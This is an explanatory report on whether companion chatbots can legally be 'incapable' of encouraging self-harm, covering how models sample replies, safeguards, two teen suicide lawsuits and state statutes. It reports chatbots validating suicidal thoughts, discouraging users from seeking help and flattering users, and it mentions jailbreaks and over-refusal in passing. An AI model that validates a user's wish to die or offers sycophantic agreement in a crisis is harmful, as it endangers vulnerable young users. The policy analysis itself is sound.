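# Whether a language model can meet a legal standard of being incapable of encouraging self-harm

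## How chatbots produce harmful replies and why legislators acted

Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Companies market some of them, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or mentors. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can serve the same purpose, and legal definitions often cover them too. After two American teenagers who had talked at length with chatbots died by suicide, legislators began to write rules about what such a system may tell a child about self-harm. California's legislature passed one of the strictest bills in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. According to the legislature's analysis, *AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Whether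 any chatbot could meet that condition depends first on how it produces a reply.

### From probabilities to a reply

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a score for every token that could come next. A token is a fragment of text, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill on children and chatbots, describes how developers train such a model. They feed incomplete sequences of tokens, taken from books, articles and web pages, into a network of nodes with adjustable connections. The network predicts the next token, and after each wrong prediction the training program adjusts the connections slightly. The finished model mostly holds statistical patterns rather than stored sentences, so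 nobody can read through all the replies it might give and delete the bad ones.

To produce a reply, the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. It adds that token to the text, runs the model again on the lengthened text, draws the next token, and carries on until it draws one that marks the end of the reply. The usual formula for the probabilities is

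p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting that engineers call the temperature. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 3.5 per cent. At 0.5 they are about 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent. Suppose the third token opens a reply that nobody wants. A thousand runs at the higher temperature would produce it about 35 times, and a thousand runs at the lower one about twice.

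The random draw is one reason why the same question can get different answers. A single early token can have a large effect because the model computes every later probability from the text so far. A reply that opens with agreement, for example, will probably go on agreeing. Some companies reduce the variation by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw, or by always taking the most likely one. Answers still differ because the model's input usually includes more than the question, such as the conversation so far, the company's hidden instructions and, in some products, information saved from earlier conversations. If two teenagers type the same sentence, one as a first message and the other after three months of daily talk, the model will receive two very different inputs.

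Randomness makes a chatbot's replies vary, but encouragement of self-harm has other causes. One is the training text, which includes some of the worst material on the internet. Another is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The committee's analysis traces sycophancy to a later stage of training, in which developers use human feedback to make the model more helpful and end up rewarding replies that validate what the user already thinks. It cites a 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often, on average, than crowdsourced human responses. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the replies had become too flattering. Agreement that does little harm in everyday conversation can be dangerous when a user has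 just written that life is not worth living.

Long conversations may make this worse. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes, describe a feedback loop in which agreeable replies strengthen a vulnerable user's belief, the user states it more firmly, and that statement becomes input for the next reply. The argument is based on how the technology works and is supported by clinical reports. Psychiatrists have described dozens of patients with delusions after prolonged chatbot use, but experts do not claim that the chatbots caused them. Role-play can also lead to harm, because a model that continues a tragic love story in character can produce lines that suit the story but are terrible advice for the user.

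### The model and the system around it

People rarely talk to a language model directly. They usually use a deployed system, which combines a model with the instructions, filters, account settings and other software that a company has put around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-4o is one of many models OpenAI has used in it. The law regulates the system. California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system "with a natural language interface" that can meet a user's social needs, and places the duties on the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users.

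An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association has disputed that chatbots can be separated so neatly from the models they run on. It told California's legislators that the model supplies a chatbot's core intelligence, so a rule for chatbots would break the technology that adults and children alike rely on. One model does often serve millions of users of every age. But an operator can run the same model behind one set of filters for a 15-year-old and another for an adult, and the two systems may fail at different rates, so testing the model without filters shows little about how often either system fails.

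In this report, a failure is a reply that counts as encouraging self-harm under a stated definition, and a safeguard is any part of the system that should prevent failures. Some safeguards are inside the model. Developers train it further on examples of declining dangerous requests and responding to distress with care, which makes harmful replies less likely. Operators then add system instructions, a text that precedes every conversation and that the user does not see. It might state, for example, that the user is a minor. The model processes these instructions as more input, so they change the probability of different replies, often strongly, but do not guarantee the output as ordinary program code would.

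A classifier is a program separate from the chatbot, often a smaller model, that scores how likely a piece of text is to concern, say, suicide. An input classifier checks what the user has typed, and an output classifier checks the reply, ideally before the user sees it. (Snap uses a cruder method in its My AI chatbot, blocking drug-related keywords.) The operator has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system steps in. If the threshold is low, the system will interrupt a pupil writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Engineers use the term over-refusal for declining or cutting off a harmless or helpful conversation. With a high threshold, the system will miss a teenager who hints at despair without naming it.

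The operator decides how the system responds to a classifier's score. The most common response is a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a suicide hotline or text line. The system can also end the conversation, pass it to a human reviewer or alert a parent. After the second of the two deaths, OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. Meta introduced daily time limits for teenagers and chat summaries for their parents. These age-based settings don't protect a child whom the system mistakes for an adult.

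Operators look for gaps in these safeguards by red-teaming, a form of testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts that produce a failure at a stated level of effort. The residual failure rate is the share of replies, conversations or users affected by a failure with all safeguards running. The attack success rate is a poor guide to the residual failure rate because most distressed teenagers are not trying to make the system fail.

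Even a very low rate of harmful replies can affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. According to OpenAI's figures from autumn 2025, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people, express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to one in ten thousand of them, a rate chosen only for illustration, 120 people would receive one every week.

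### Two deaths and the bills that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent a lot of time on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed some of the company's technology. She alleged that a chatbot imitating a television character had drawn her son into an intimate relationship and encouraged him shortly before he died. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) describes the suit as one of the first in the United States to accuse an AI company of failing to protect children from psychological harm.

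Garcia's allegation never reached a jury, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit and several others. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. Character.AI had already announced, in October 2025, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company filed for bankruptcy a year after that announcement, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

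Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him information about methods.

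OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its warnings, and that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In a court filing quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, OpenAI lists "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of his death. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025).

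Much of what both sides say could be true. A system can show a user a hotline number a hundred times and still encourage self-harm in its other replies. The number of referrals is evidence about one safeguard, but not about what those other replies contained.

The parents also allege a failure that has little to do with the randomness of language models. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they accuse OpenAI of being able to stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, but using these abilities against requests for copyrighted material and not in conversations about self-harm. They say the company's monitoring software repeatedly flagged their son's messages and nobody acted. If a court accepts this, the fault will lie at least partly in how OpenAI chose to handle warnings it already had.

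By mid-October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Eight of them filed on the same day, mainly alleging that the company had made unfounded safety claims. Private plaintiffs had filed more than a dozen other cases, and California's courts had joined many of these into one coordinated proceeding.

Supporters of AB 1064, the vetoed 2025 bill, also cited both deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. He had signed a different bill, SB 243, which requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Other child-safety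 advocates objected to its content and the process, and the two organizations dropped it.

The legislature returned to the subject with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law limits how long minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill.

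The vetoed bill and the two that became law differ in what they regulate as well as in strictness. An incapability standard, such as the one in California's AB 1064, covers what a system could ever do. An output prohibition covers what the system actually did, so one forbidden reply breaks it however careful the operator was. A measures standard covers what the operator did to prevent such replies, and SB 243's requirement for a protocol is largely of this type. The question is whether software that draws its words from a probability distribution can ever satisfy an incapability standard and, if it cannot, what failure rate an operator could honestly certify instead.

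## The wording of the statutes

California's legislature set out its incapability standard in *AB 1064*, under which an operator "shall not make a companion chatbot available to a child unless" the system "is not foreseeably capable of" six listed kinds of behaviour. The first includes encouraging the child to engage in self-harm or suicidal ideation. Whether an operator could ever comply depends mainly on the words "capable" and "foreseeably". Connecticut's legislators began with nearly the same wording and then replaced it. New York's legislators wrote a ban on what a chatbot's design features do. California has since turned to rules about the operator's precautions.

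### What "capable" means

A thing is capable of whatever it can do, even if it rarely does it. A car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour is capable of that speed even if its owner never drives faster than 80. Likewise, a chatbot that would encourage self-harm in one conversation out of ten million is capable of encouraging it. California's bill sets no acceptable failure rate.

An operator would have broken the rule by giving a child access to such a chatbot, even if the chatbot had never produced a harmful reply. The attorney general could have sued for $25,000 per violation. The bill does not define a violation, but if each child with access counted as one, a service with 1,000 young users would have faced $25 million in penalties. A child, or a parent acting for the child, could also have sued, but only after the child had suffered actual harm.

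The chatbot had to be incapable of everything on the list, which also included offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, and "prioritizing validation" of a user's beliefs over accuracy or the child's safety. Because of the last item, an operator that had eliminated encouragement of self-harm would still have had to eliminate sycophancy.

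Earlier drafts of the bill took likelihood into account. One would have created a standards board to sort AI products for children into risk levels, weighing the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm against the expected benefits. The legislature removed the board and the weighing before it passed the bill. The removal gives a court only weak grounds to infer that legislators knew how to write a test of likelihood and decided against one, because supporters gave another reason for the cuts. Tosney's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the Assembly staff's last analysis of the bill, quotes them as saying that the author narrowed it in response to California's budget problems.

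The double negative in "unless" and "not" may also affect who bears the burden of proof. The bill prohibits all companion chatbots for children and then makes an exception for those without the listed capabilities. Courts often expect the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies. An operator might therefore have had to prove that its chatbot could not foreseeably encourage self-harm, which is much harder than waiting for the attorney general to prove that it could.

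### Whose foresight, and of what

"Foreseeably" is the only word in the sentence that could limit "capable", and the bill does not define it either. It could refer to what the operator actually expected or to what a reasonable operator would have expected. The rest of the bill supports the second reading. Its rule on users' ages protects an operator until 2027 if the operator has no "actual knowledge" that the user is a child. The drafters could have used the same phrase for the chatbot's capabilities but did not. Foreseeability in tort law also normally depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would anticipate.

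What the operator must foresee is harder to settle. If it is enough to foresee that the chatbot might encourage self-harm at some time, under some input, then "foreseeably" excludes almost nothing, because anyone who knows how a language model selects its words can foresee that. The word narrows the standard more if it refers to the conditions of use, so that a chatbot is foreseeably capable of what it might do when children use it in ways an operator should expect. Those conditions would include a 15-year-old who claims to be writing a story to get round a refusal, but probably not a researcher who spends weeks writing software to defeat the safeguards.

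According to the bill's findings, which describe the problem before the rules begin, long conversations "degrade the effectiveness of safety guardrails", and safeguards work less well when users express distress indirectly. These findings would have made it very hard for an operator to argue in court that a failure was unforeseeable if it occurred in a long conversation with a teenager who hinted at despair.

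Scale complicates the matter further. Suppose that a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation out of a million, and that each conversation carries the same independent risk. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 1 per cent for a small operator with 10,000 conversations and more than 99 per cent for a large one with five million. If the rule covers any failure that an operator should expect to happen somewhere, the same software could be lawful for the small company and unlawful for the large one. The bill refers to encouraging "the child", in the singular, so a court could avoid this result by considering the risk to each child separately. A child who had 1,000 conversations with this chatbot would face a risk of about 0.1 per cent, whatever the size of the company. The bill does not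 specify whether a risk of 0.1 per cent is foreseeable.

### Whether the rule punishes testing

Red-teaming seems to put an operator in a worse legal position under such a rule. If a company runs 10,000 simulated conversations and finds three in which its chatbot encourages self-harm, it can no longer call such a failure unforeseeable. A competitor that runs no tests has no such record, so on this view the rule rewards companies for not testing. Published research creates a similar problem, because a paper describing a jailbreak puts every operator on notice that its own chatbot may have the same weakness.

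The objection would be decisive if "foreseeably" meant what the operator actually foresaw. If it means what a reasonable operator would have foreseen, the competitor is no safer from liability, because a reasonable operator would have tested a product that it offers to children. The competitor would also have had access to the same published research and legislative findings. Testing would therefore have added little to an operator's liability, but this does little to help operators, since the literal rule would have applied to chatbots whether or not they had been tested.

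An internal test report could still have hurt the company in court. The bill allowed a harmed child to seek punitive damages, and a report showing that managers knew of a weakness and released the chatbot anyway would have been strong evidence for awarding them. Tort law creates the same risk. But testing also lets a company fix what it finds. The rule concerns the chatbot that children can use, so a record of a weakness that engineers removed before release would not by itself show that the released version had it.

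A more convincing form of the objection is that the literal rule gives a company no credit for testing. Testing can prove that a chatbot is capable of producing a harmful reply, but even a million harmless replies do not prove that it is incapable. A company that tested thoroughly, fixed the problems it found and measured a very low remaining failure rate would have been in breach just like a company that had done nothing. A careful company would still have had moral and commercial reasons to test, but the statute would not have added a legal one.

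A court that wanted to avoid this result could have read the rule more narrowly. Under the best narrow reading, a chatbot is foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm if a reasonable operator, informed by competent testing, would expect it to do so when children use it in predictable ways. The test would apply to the whole system offered to children, with its safeguards running, not just the model. Predictable use would include long conversations, indirect hints, role-play and the simple workarounds that teenagers share.

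This reading has good support. Courts try to give effect to every word of a statute, and the exception after "unless" would have no effect if no chatbot could meet the standard. The complaint in the findings is about companion chatbots that "lack adequate safety protections", which implies that some protections could be adequate. The staff analysis at one point describes the bill as covering chatbots that "foreseeably engage in" the worst behaviours, which suggests conduct that is expected more than conduct that is merely possible.

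The legislature chose and kept the word "capable", which weighs against the narrow reading. The narrow reading also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so an operator with a measured rate of one in 100,000 would still not know whether it had complied. A judge might have adopted this reading after a few years of litigation, but a company facing penalties and punitive damages could not have relied on it when deciding in advance whether to admit teenagers.

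### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 without discussing the meaning of "capable". In his message, which *Governor's Veto* reproduces in full, he expressed his fear of an unintended ban and argued that adolescents need to learn how AI works and how to judge its output for bias and misinformation, which they cannot do if the state keeps them away from it. He pointed to SB 243 as the framework to build on and promised to work with the legislature on another bill the following year.

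The fear of a ban came partly from an industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The coalition told legislators that it was "not clear how a general-purpose AI model would comply" without excluding everyone under 18. It argued that the same weight-loss advice may help one teenager and encourage an eating disorder in another, and that the system cannot distinguish between them unless the user reveals the difference. It expected companies to withdraw tutoring and translation tools from minors as well.

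The bill banned certain companion features for minors, but the veto message treats it as a ban on nearly all chatbots. The bill defined a companion chatbot as a system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing three things together: retaining information from prior interactions to personalize later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system that did only two of these fell outside the definition. An operator could therefore have offered children a chatbot without memory of earlier sessions, and the incapability standard would not have applied to it. An engineer can switch off that kind of memory with certainty, because it is ordinary software. This reading of the definition is somewhat uncertain, because a court might have counted earlier messages in the same conversation as "prior interactions".

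Before the veto, Common Sense Media and other supporters of the bill reported that in their own tests, chatbots including Meta AI and Character.AI "easily" produced dangerous advice. They attributed the harm to design choices that imitate attachment and intimacy. In their view, the bill's purpose was to keep children away from such products until companies had made them safe.

The bill had passed the Assembly by 60 votes to 8 and the Senate by 31 to 6. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but in January 2026 the legislature struck the veto from its agenda, and the bill did not become law.

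### Connecticut replaces "capable"

An earlier version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), Substitute Bill No. 5, contained an incapability standard. It barred operators from providing a companion to anyone under 18 "if it is reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" encouraging self-harm. The bill did not use California's double negative, so the state would probably have had to prove the capability. It also applied "reasonably foreseeable" to the whole statement, which makes it clearer that the standard is what a reasonable person would foresee. Neither change would have helped an operator much, because a reasonable person can foresee that a language model will sometimes fail.

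Connecticut legislators dropped this wording before they passed the bill, so summaries based on the earlier version describe a ban that was not enacted. Under section 6 of the final law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15, 2026), an operator may provide a companion to a minor if it has adopted measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the companion from encouraging self-harm. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

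The change applies the test to the operator instead of the chatbot. An operator with good enough measures would not violate section 6 because of one harmful reply, but it would if its measures were poor, even if no harmful reply came to light. The words "to prevent" describe the purpose of the measures and do not mean that they must always succeed. Testing also becomes useful to the operator, because the results can show that its safeguards match or surpass those of other companies.

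The rule's strictness depends on what counts as an industry standard, a term the Act's definitions for this part do not explain. If most operators use weak safeguards, a company could argue that weak safeguards are the standard. The attorney general could answer that a standard must come from a recognized body or from expert practice, and that a bad practice does not become a standard just because it is common. Until a court or a standards organization settles the question, companies that helped set the industry's practice will have considerable influence over what the law requires of them.

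Section 5 adds a duty towards users of every age. A companion must have a protocol that uses "evidence-based methods" to detect expressions "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide or self-harm, and to take measures that keep the companion from encouraging either. The earlier version called for "reasonable efforts" to detect any expression of risk. The final text requires evidence for the methods, but the word "clearly" excludes many of the indirect hints that California's legislators had identified as a weak point of current safeguards.

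Connecticut also weakened enforcement. The earlier version set penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of section 6 and let users sue for actual and punitive damages. Under the Act, a violation is an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and only the attorney general can enforce the rule. An operator has a defence if it knew or had reason to believe that the user was an adult.

### New York's "design features"

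New York took the opposite approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051-B on 28 October 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. It defines these as design features that do any of twelve things "at any point" during an interaction, including generating outputs that endorse, promote or "facilitate" suicide or self-harm. Others include flattering the user, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have human emotions.

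The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" through a natural language interface, so it appears to include general-purpose assistants. An operator may provide the listed features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to determine this. A user who only claims to be an adult must receive the version for children. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

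*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck and her colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organization, consider it an open question whether a single bad output can break the law. The definition does not expressly require a pattern of bad outputs. Brinsa, a consultant, concludes that a company should not rely on its chatbot's generally good behaviour.

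An operator could reply that the law prohibits features, not outputs. A design feature is normally something a designer has chosen, such as a persona, a memory function or a notification that prompts a child to return to the conversation. On this argument, a reply that occurs once in ten million conversations, against the operator's instructions and despite its filters, is an accident of the design. The operator could add that "at any point" refers to timing, so that a feature is unsafe whether it produces the harmful output in the first message or the four-hundredth, but the phrase does not settle how often it must do so.

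This defence works well for some of the twelve items but badly for self-harm. Using a child's old disclosures is clearly a designed function, but no company designs a feature to promote suicide. If the law covers only deliberate features, the self-harm item will hardly ever apply. To give the item some effect, a court would probably have to count the text generator itself, or its combination with weak safeguards, as the design feature. One harmful output would then be evidence that the feature generates such outputs. The legislature had time to choose other words. The New York State Senate had already used "at any point" in the previous version of the bill, and it kept the phrase when it renamed the prohibited features.

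The law therefore comes close to prohibiting any output that encourages self-harm, although an operator could raise an untested defence based on the word "design". Unlike Connecticut's law, it does not protect an operator that took reasonable care. The attorney general can choose not to sue over an isolated reply, and a court can set the penalty far below the maximum. But officials would make those decisions after the failure, so an operator cannot count on them beforehand.

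Another item on the list covers features that use information about a user's mental health, physical health or personal life that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This restriction may make users less safe. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Wednesday asks an ambiguous question about medicine, a system that remembered Monday's conversation could treat the question with more caution, but the law seems to forbid this. Brinsa relays a similar example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the chatbot may be unable to use that information the next day to warn the child about a chocolate bar.

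Both states' laws still use incapability to define exemptions. New York exempts a customer-service chatbot only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Connecticut exempts chatbots in video games only if, among other conditions, they "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. If such a chatbot runs on a general language model, a persistent user may be able to lead it off the subject. The exemption, read literally, would then not apply. In New York, the operator would have to follow the whole law even if its chatbot had never said anything harmful. A chatbot limited to a menu of prewritten answers would easily meet the condition.

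Reactions to the New York law are divided. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, considers it deeply flawed. The group expects companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and thinks the law's vague wording raises free speech problems under the First Amendment. Gluck told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

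The wording could still change. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that New York's governors can agree with the legislature on chapter amendments, which alter a law after it passes. Hochul signed S9051-B with an approval memorandum, a document in which governors sometimes record such agreements. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also mentions a news report that gives the law's starting date as 1 June 2027, but the Senate's text, ABC News and LaCasse all give 1 January.

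### Rules about precautions

California's SB 243 was already in force when New York acted. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and its main duties began on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to report on it every year from July 2027. A harmful reply does not automatically breach the duty to have a protocol, but it may be evidence that the protocol was inadequate. Operators must also remind minors that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks. Private individuals can sue under the law, which PYMNTS says raises the stakes for companies.

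California's later law, SB 1119, regulates operators' practices in more detail. Operators must assess the risks that their chatbots pose to children, show how they have tried to eliminate those risks and submit to an independent audit. Gluck describes the law as a governance framework, with required testing, stronger parental controls and limits on emotionally manipulative behaviour. Because SB 1119 requires operators to look for failures, they cannot protect themselves by choosing not to look, which largely answers the objection that strict rules discourage testing.

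The verb "prevent" can still make a law of this kind ambiguous. A duty to take measures *to* prevent harmful replies concerns effort, but a duty to have measures *that* prevent them could require success, because a filter that lets one through has, strictly speaking, failed to prevent it. A statute that looks like a measures standard could thus contain an output prohibition. The word "reasonable" guards against this, since one failure in a million conversations would not by itself make a measure unreasonable. Brinsa reports that SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, which suggests a duty of effort. He contrasts this with New York, where a company cannot cite a comparable process in its defence.

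Congress has considered a rule based on the operator's state of mind in the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. In its original form, the bill would bar minors from AI companions altogether. It would also make it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or self-injury. The objection about testing is stronger here than in California, because a test report is direct evidence of what a company knew. Including recklessness reduces but does not remove the advantage of ignorance. A year after the senators introduced the bill, LaCasse still described the states as acting "in lieu of federal action".

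Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, by LaCasse's count. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards. The bills have much in common, and Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sorted their main requirements into six groups, including transparency, age checks and the prevention of harmful content. But two laws in the same group can differ on whether an operator that took every reasonable precaution is still liable for one bad reply, as the rules on self-harm in this table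 do.

| Rule | Wording | What breaks it | Defence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm | Giving a child access to a chatbot with that capability | From 2027, a reasonable determination that the user is not a child; before then, no actual knowledge that the user is one | $25,000 per violation; private suits after actual harm |
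| Connecticut Substitute Bill No. 5, section 6 (replaced) | "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" encouraging self-harm | Providing such a companion to a minor | A reasonable determination that the user is an adult | Up to $25,000 per violation; private suits |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, section 6 | Measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent encouragement of self-harm | Providing a companion to a minor without such measures | Knowledge or reason to believe that the user is an adult | Remedies for unfair trade practices; attorney general only |
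| New York S9051-B | Design features that "at any point" generate outputs promoting or facilitating self-harm | Providing such a feature to a minor or to a user of unchecked age; possibly a single output | An approved age check showing that the user is an adult | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus other remedies; attorney general only |
| California SB 243 | A protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Operating without the protocol | Having the protocol in place | Private suits |

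## What counts as encouraging self-harm

Testers need a rule for which replies count as failures before they can calculate a model's failure rate. The American statutes on chatbots use the verbs "encourage", "promote" and "facilitate" but define none of them. Two testers could apply different definitions to the same conversations and report rates that differ twentyfold, even if both counted correctly.

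### Six kinds of harmful reply

A chatbot's reply can harm a suicidal teenager in several ways. It can urge the user to self-harm, or endorse self-harm by presenting it as reasonable, noble or romantic. It can validate a wish to die, for example by agreeing that the user is a burden to the family. It can facilitate the act with information or practical help, or discourage the user from turning to other people. It can also fail to intervene when the user shows a sign of danger that an attentive adult would have responded to.

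In ordinary English, both "encourage" and "promote" cover urging and endorsing. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, defines the two verbs in its *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), which covers social media and search services and which American courts need not follow. Under the guidance, content encourages suicide if it "could persuade others to contemplate suicide" or could make an attempt more likely. It promotes suicide if it publicises, supports or recommends suicide, even implicitly. Content that romanticises or normalises suicide meets both definitions.

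It is less clear whether validating a wish to die counts. The laws of California and Connecticut cover encouraging "suicidal ideation" (thinking about suicide) as well as self-harm, so a reply that strengthens the thought without recommending the act probably counts there. The New York State Senate left ideation out of its item on self-harm, so the attorney general there would have to argue that validation amounts to endorsement, or rely on the separate item on flattery and sycophancy.

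"Encourage" is a poor description of facilitation, because a neutral answer to a factual question can help someone to self-harm without recommending it. British rules for children mention instructions separately, covering content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide. New York's law includes the word "facilitate". The self-harm provisions of California's SB 1119 use only "encouraging" and "promotes", so they might not cover a neutral answer about methods. However, the same law requires operators to mitigate any reasonably foreseeable risk of physical harm to children that their risk assessments identify, which should cover most such cases.

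All three states list discouraging help-seeking separately. SB 1119, for example, requires reasonable measures to avoid discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult. None of the three verbs covers a mere failure to intervene. California and Connecticut address that through the duty to refer users to crisis services.

### Intent, effect and the reader

In the United Kingdom, the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it a crime to do something "capable of encouraging or assisting" serious self-harm with the intention of encouraging or assisting it, even if nobody comes to harm. "Capable" is a low threshold, but the intent requirement keeps the offence narrow. California's AB 1064, where the word "capable" caused a lot of trouble, set the same low threshold without requiring intent.

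Intent is a poor test for chatbots. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can intend anything, and operators hardly ever want their users to self-harm, so a test of intent would excuse nearly every harmful reply. Ofcom does not require intent for content that harms children, and neither do the state rules on self-harm. Raters also cannot see purpose in a transcript. A draft of SB 1119 analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined sycophancy as validation with "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The enacted law refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which a rater can judge by reading the conversation.

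The test also can't be the actual effect on the user, because raters rarely know what a user did after reading a reply, and a reply that urges suicide is a failure even if the teenager doesn't take it seriously. The test therefore has to be the expected effect on some kind of reader, and the result depends heavily on which kind. SB 1119 defines psychological harm in terms of "a reasonable child", but most reasonable children are not suicidal and may dismiss a remark that would endanger a child who is. Ofcom warns that even some well-meant accounts of recovery may encourage self-harm among children in crisis, so raters who always imagined the most fragile reader possible would have to fail some material written to prevent suicide.

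A better choice is the reader the conversation reveals. If a user has disclosed nothing, raters should picture an ordinary teenager, and if the user has hinted at despair, a teenager in despair. As a working definition, a failure is a reply that a competent rater, knowing everything the system could draw on, would expect to make self-harm or suicide more attractive, more acceptable or easier for a young person in that state. This covers urging or endorsing either act, validating a wish to die, and facilitating either act after signs of risk. Testers should separately count replies that discourage seeking help and replies that fail to intervene when they should, because the statutes treat these separately and they need different fixes.

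### Hard cases

In a letter reproduced in *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, the industry coalition opposing the bill argued that ordinary weight-loss advice "could be considered encouragement" if the user has an undisclosed eating disorder, and that the operator would be liable for it. This example is a good test of any definition of encouraging self-harm.

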